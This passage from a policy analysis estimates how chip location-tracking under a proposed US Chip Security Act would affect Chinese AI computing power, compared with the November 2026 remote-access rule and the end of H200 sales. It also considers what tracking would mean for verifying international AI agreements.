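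A company that loses its supply of Nvidia chips may have to pay engineers to rewrite and retest its programs for CANN. If that work costs, say, 40 million yuan, the company won't get the money back when Nvidia chips become available again. The next time it buys chips, it can choose between the two suppliers on price and speed alone, because it has already paid the conversion cost that once kept it with Nvidia. Nvidia can therefore lose customers permanently because of a temporary shortage.

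Each company that switches to Huawei's chips makes switching easier for the next, because engineers who use the chips intensively find faults that Huawei then fixes. Huawei has also open-sourced many parts of CANN and is connecting it to PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models. The Ascend 950 supports CUDA's style of programming, which should reduce how much code developers have to rewrite.

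But these changes also make it easier to return to Nvidia, because a program written in PyTorch needs less alteration to run on either company's chips. Epoch thinks this cycle of use and improvement has barely begun. Tracking would also affect only some developers. The 240,000 H100-equivalents it would stop each year in the middle case are about 5% of the IFP's 4.6 million total. The earlier controls and the November rule put far more developers in the same position.

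### Comparison with the November rule and the end of H200 sales

The November 2026 rule on remote access affects much more computing power than tracking would. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. The IFP had expected all remote access to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

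| Measure | Computing power affected (H100-equivalents) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking, middle case | 240,000 a year | Half of Epoch's estimate of diversion in 2025 |
| November rule, existing rentals | About 1.2 million | ChinaTalk's estimate for large clusters |
| November rule, expected growth | Up to 1.8 million by the end of 2027 | IFP's forecast from before the rule |
| End of licensed H200 sales | About 320,000 a year | $2.4 billion a quarter, at an assumed $30,000 per chip |

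The H200 figure is a high estimate, because the sales behind it may have included weaker H20s and some stockpiling. Even so, ending those sales could remove more computing power than tracking would. Future sales might also have been much larger. The Institute for Progress notes that an H200 is almost six times as powerful as an H20, and that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before late 2027. But licences would not have guaranteed deliveries. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described H200 shipments into China as highly uncertain.

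The effect of the November rule depends on how BIS enforces it. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which video to show next. ChinaTalk points out that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres serving Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably TikTok's owner, ByteDance. If BIS interpreted the exemption loosely, much of the computing power in those data centres could escape the rule.

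There are early signs that the rule matters, though. Korea JoongAng Daily relays reports that the Chinese AI company Moonshot abandoned a $150 million data-centre lease in Indonesia, and that the rule could delay a model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, into 2027. Some Nvidia distributors have also told customers that they won't supply anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese businesses. If the rule prevented half the growth the IFP forecast, it would remove 900,000 H100-equivalents, almost four times as many as tracking would in the middle case.

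The rule also reduces how much tracking could add to Chinese production. Companies that lose rented chips will compete for Huawei's output, so Chinese chipmakers will have even less capacity left for buyers who lose smuggled ones. Some companies that can no longer rent may also turn to smugglers, leaving more smuggling for tracking to stop. Tracking might then deprive Chinese companies of more computing power while adding fewer Chinese chips.

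### What it would mean for verifying AI agreements

Inspectors could use a location mechanism in AI chips to verify an agreement to limit AI development. Chinese-made chips may lack one, because US law can require Nvidia to include it but cannot require the same of a Chinese company selling to Chinese customers.

Even if Huawei added the same kind of ping, American inspectors would have to trust that the company hadn't kept copies of the chips' secret keys. Chinese officials have the same problem with Nvidia. A lasting agreement would probably need a mechanism that both sides could examine, or inspections that don't depend on the chip.

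In 2026, Chinese-made chips account for at most about 4.6% of new AI computing power worldwide. The worldwide total here includes only Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents and China's 1.1 million, so adding Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips would lower the share. Tracking would leave the share at 4.6% in the low case, and raise it to 4.7% in the middle case and 6.1% in the high case. Chips that tracking stopped from being smuggled into China would still count towards the world total, because someone else would buy them.

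But tracking would also stop some American chips from disappearing. A smuggled Nvidia processor in an unknown Chinese data centre is at least as hard to count as one from Huawei. In the middle case, tracking keeps 240,000 H100-equivalents a year in known hands and adds 24,000 in Chinese chips that may be impossible to check. In the high case, it keeps about 1 million and adds 387,000. In the formula, the addition can't exceed the amount kept, because buyers can't replace more than they lost. Tracking could still harm verification overall, as critics argue, but only if its effects on investment, software or trust were much larger than the immediate effect of buyers replacing lost chips. In the middle case, those effects would have to raise the total addition tenfold just to cancel the gain.

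Officials would also learn from several years of location checks how often honest owners fail a ping, how many chips sit unused in storerooms and how smugglers try to cheat. They can't learn these things from a design on paper. If Commerce chose to keep a register of exported chips, inspectors would have a starting count, though it would not cover the smuggled chips already in China.

The loss of rented computing power may matter more for verification than anything in the middle case. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that Washington might have had strategic reasons for leaving remote access open, including being able to see what Chinese companies are doing and keeping leverage over them. When a Chinese company rents American chips in Malaysia, its supplier can see how many it uses and can cut it off. If the November rule pushes that work onto Huawei chips inside China, Washington loses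 both the view and the leverage. But the cloud companies that ChinaTalk questioned did not answer, which suggests that much of this information was available only in principle, because someone would have had to require the companies to report it.

By 2030, the number of Chinese-made chips will depend far more on memory production than on tracking. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is at least 30 times the number tracking adds in the high case, so negotiators will need a way to account for Chinese chips whether or not Congress passes the Chip Security Act. Counting chips at the factory might be easier than looking for them afterwards, because only a few Chinese factories can make advanced processors or HBM. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends building a fully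 verifiable data centre, funding research into verification and developing ways for intelligence agencies to monitor AI computing without another country's help.

Most of these methods work better with Beijing's cooperation, and tracking could make that harder to get. If Chinese officials saw location checks as a tool for enforcing American export controls, they might reject similar checks in an agreement between equals. Verifiers would then lose access to all of China's domestic output, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, not just the 24,000 that tracking adds in the middle case.
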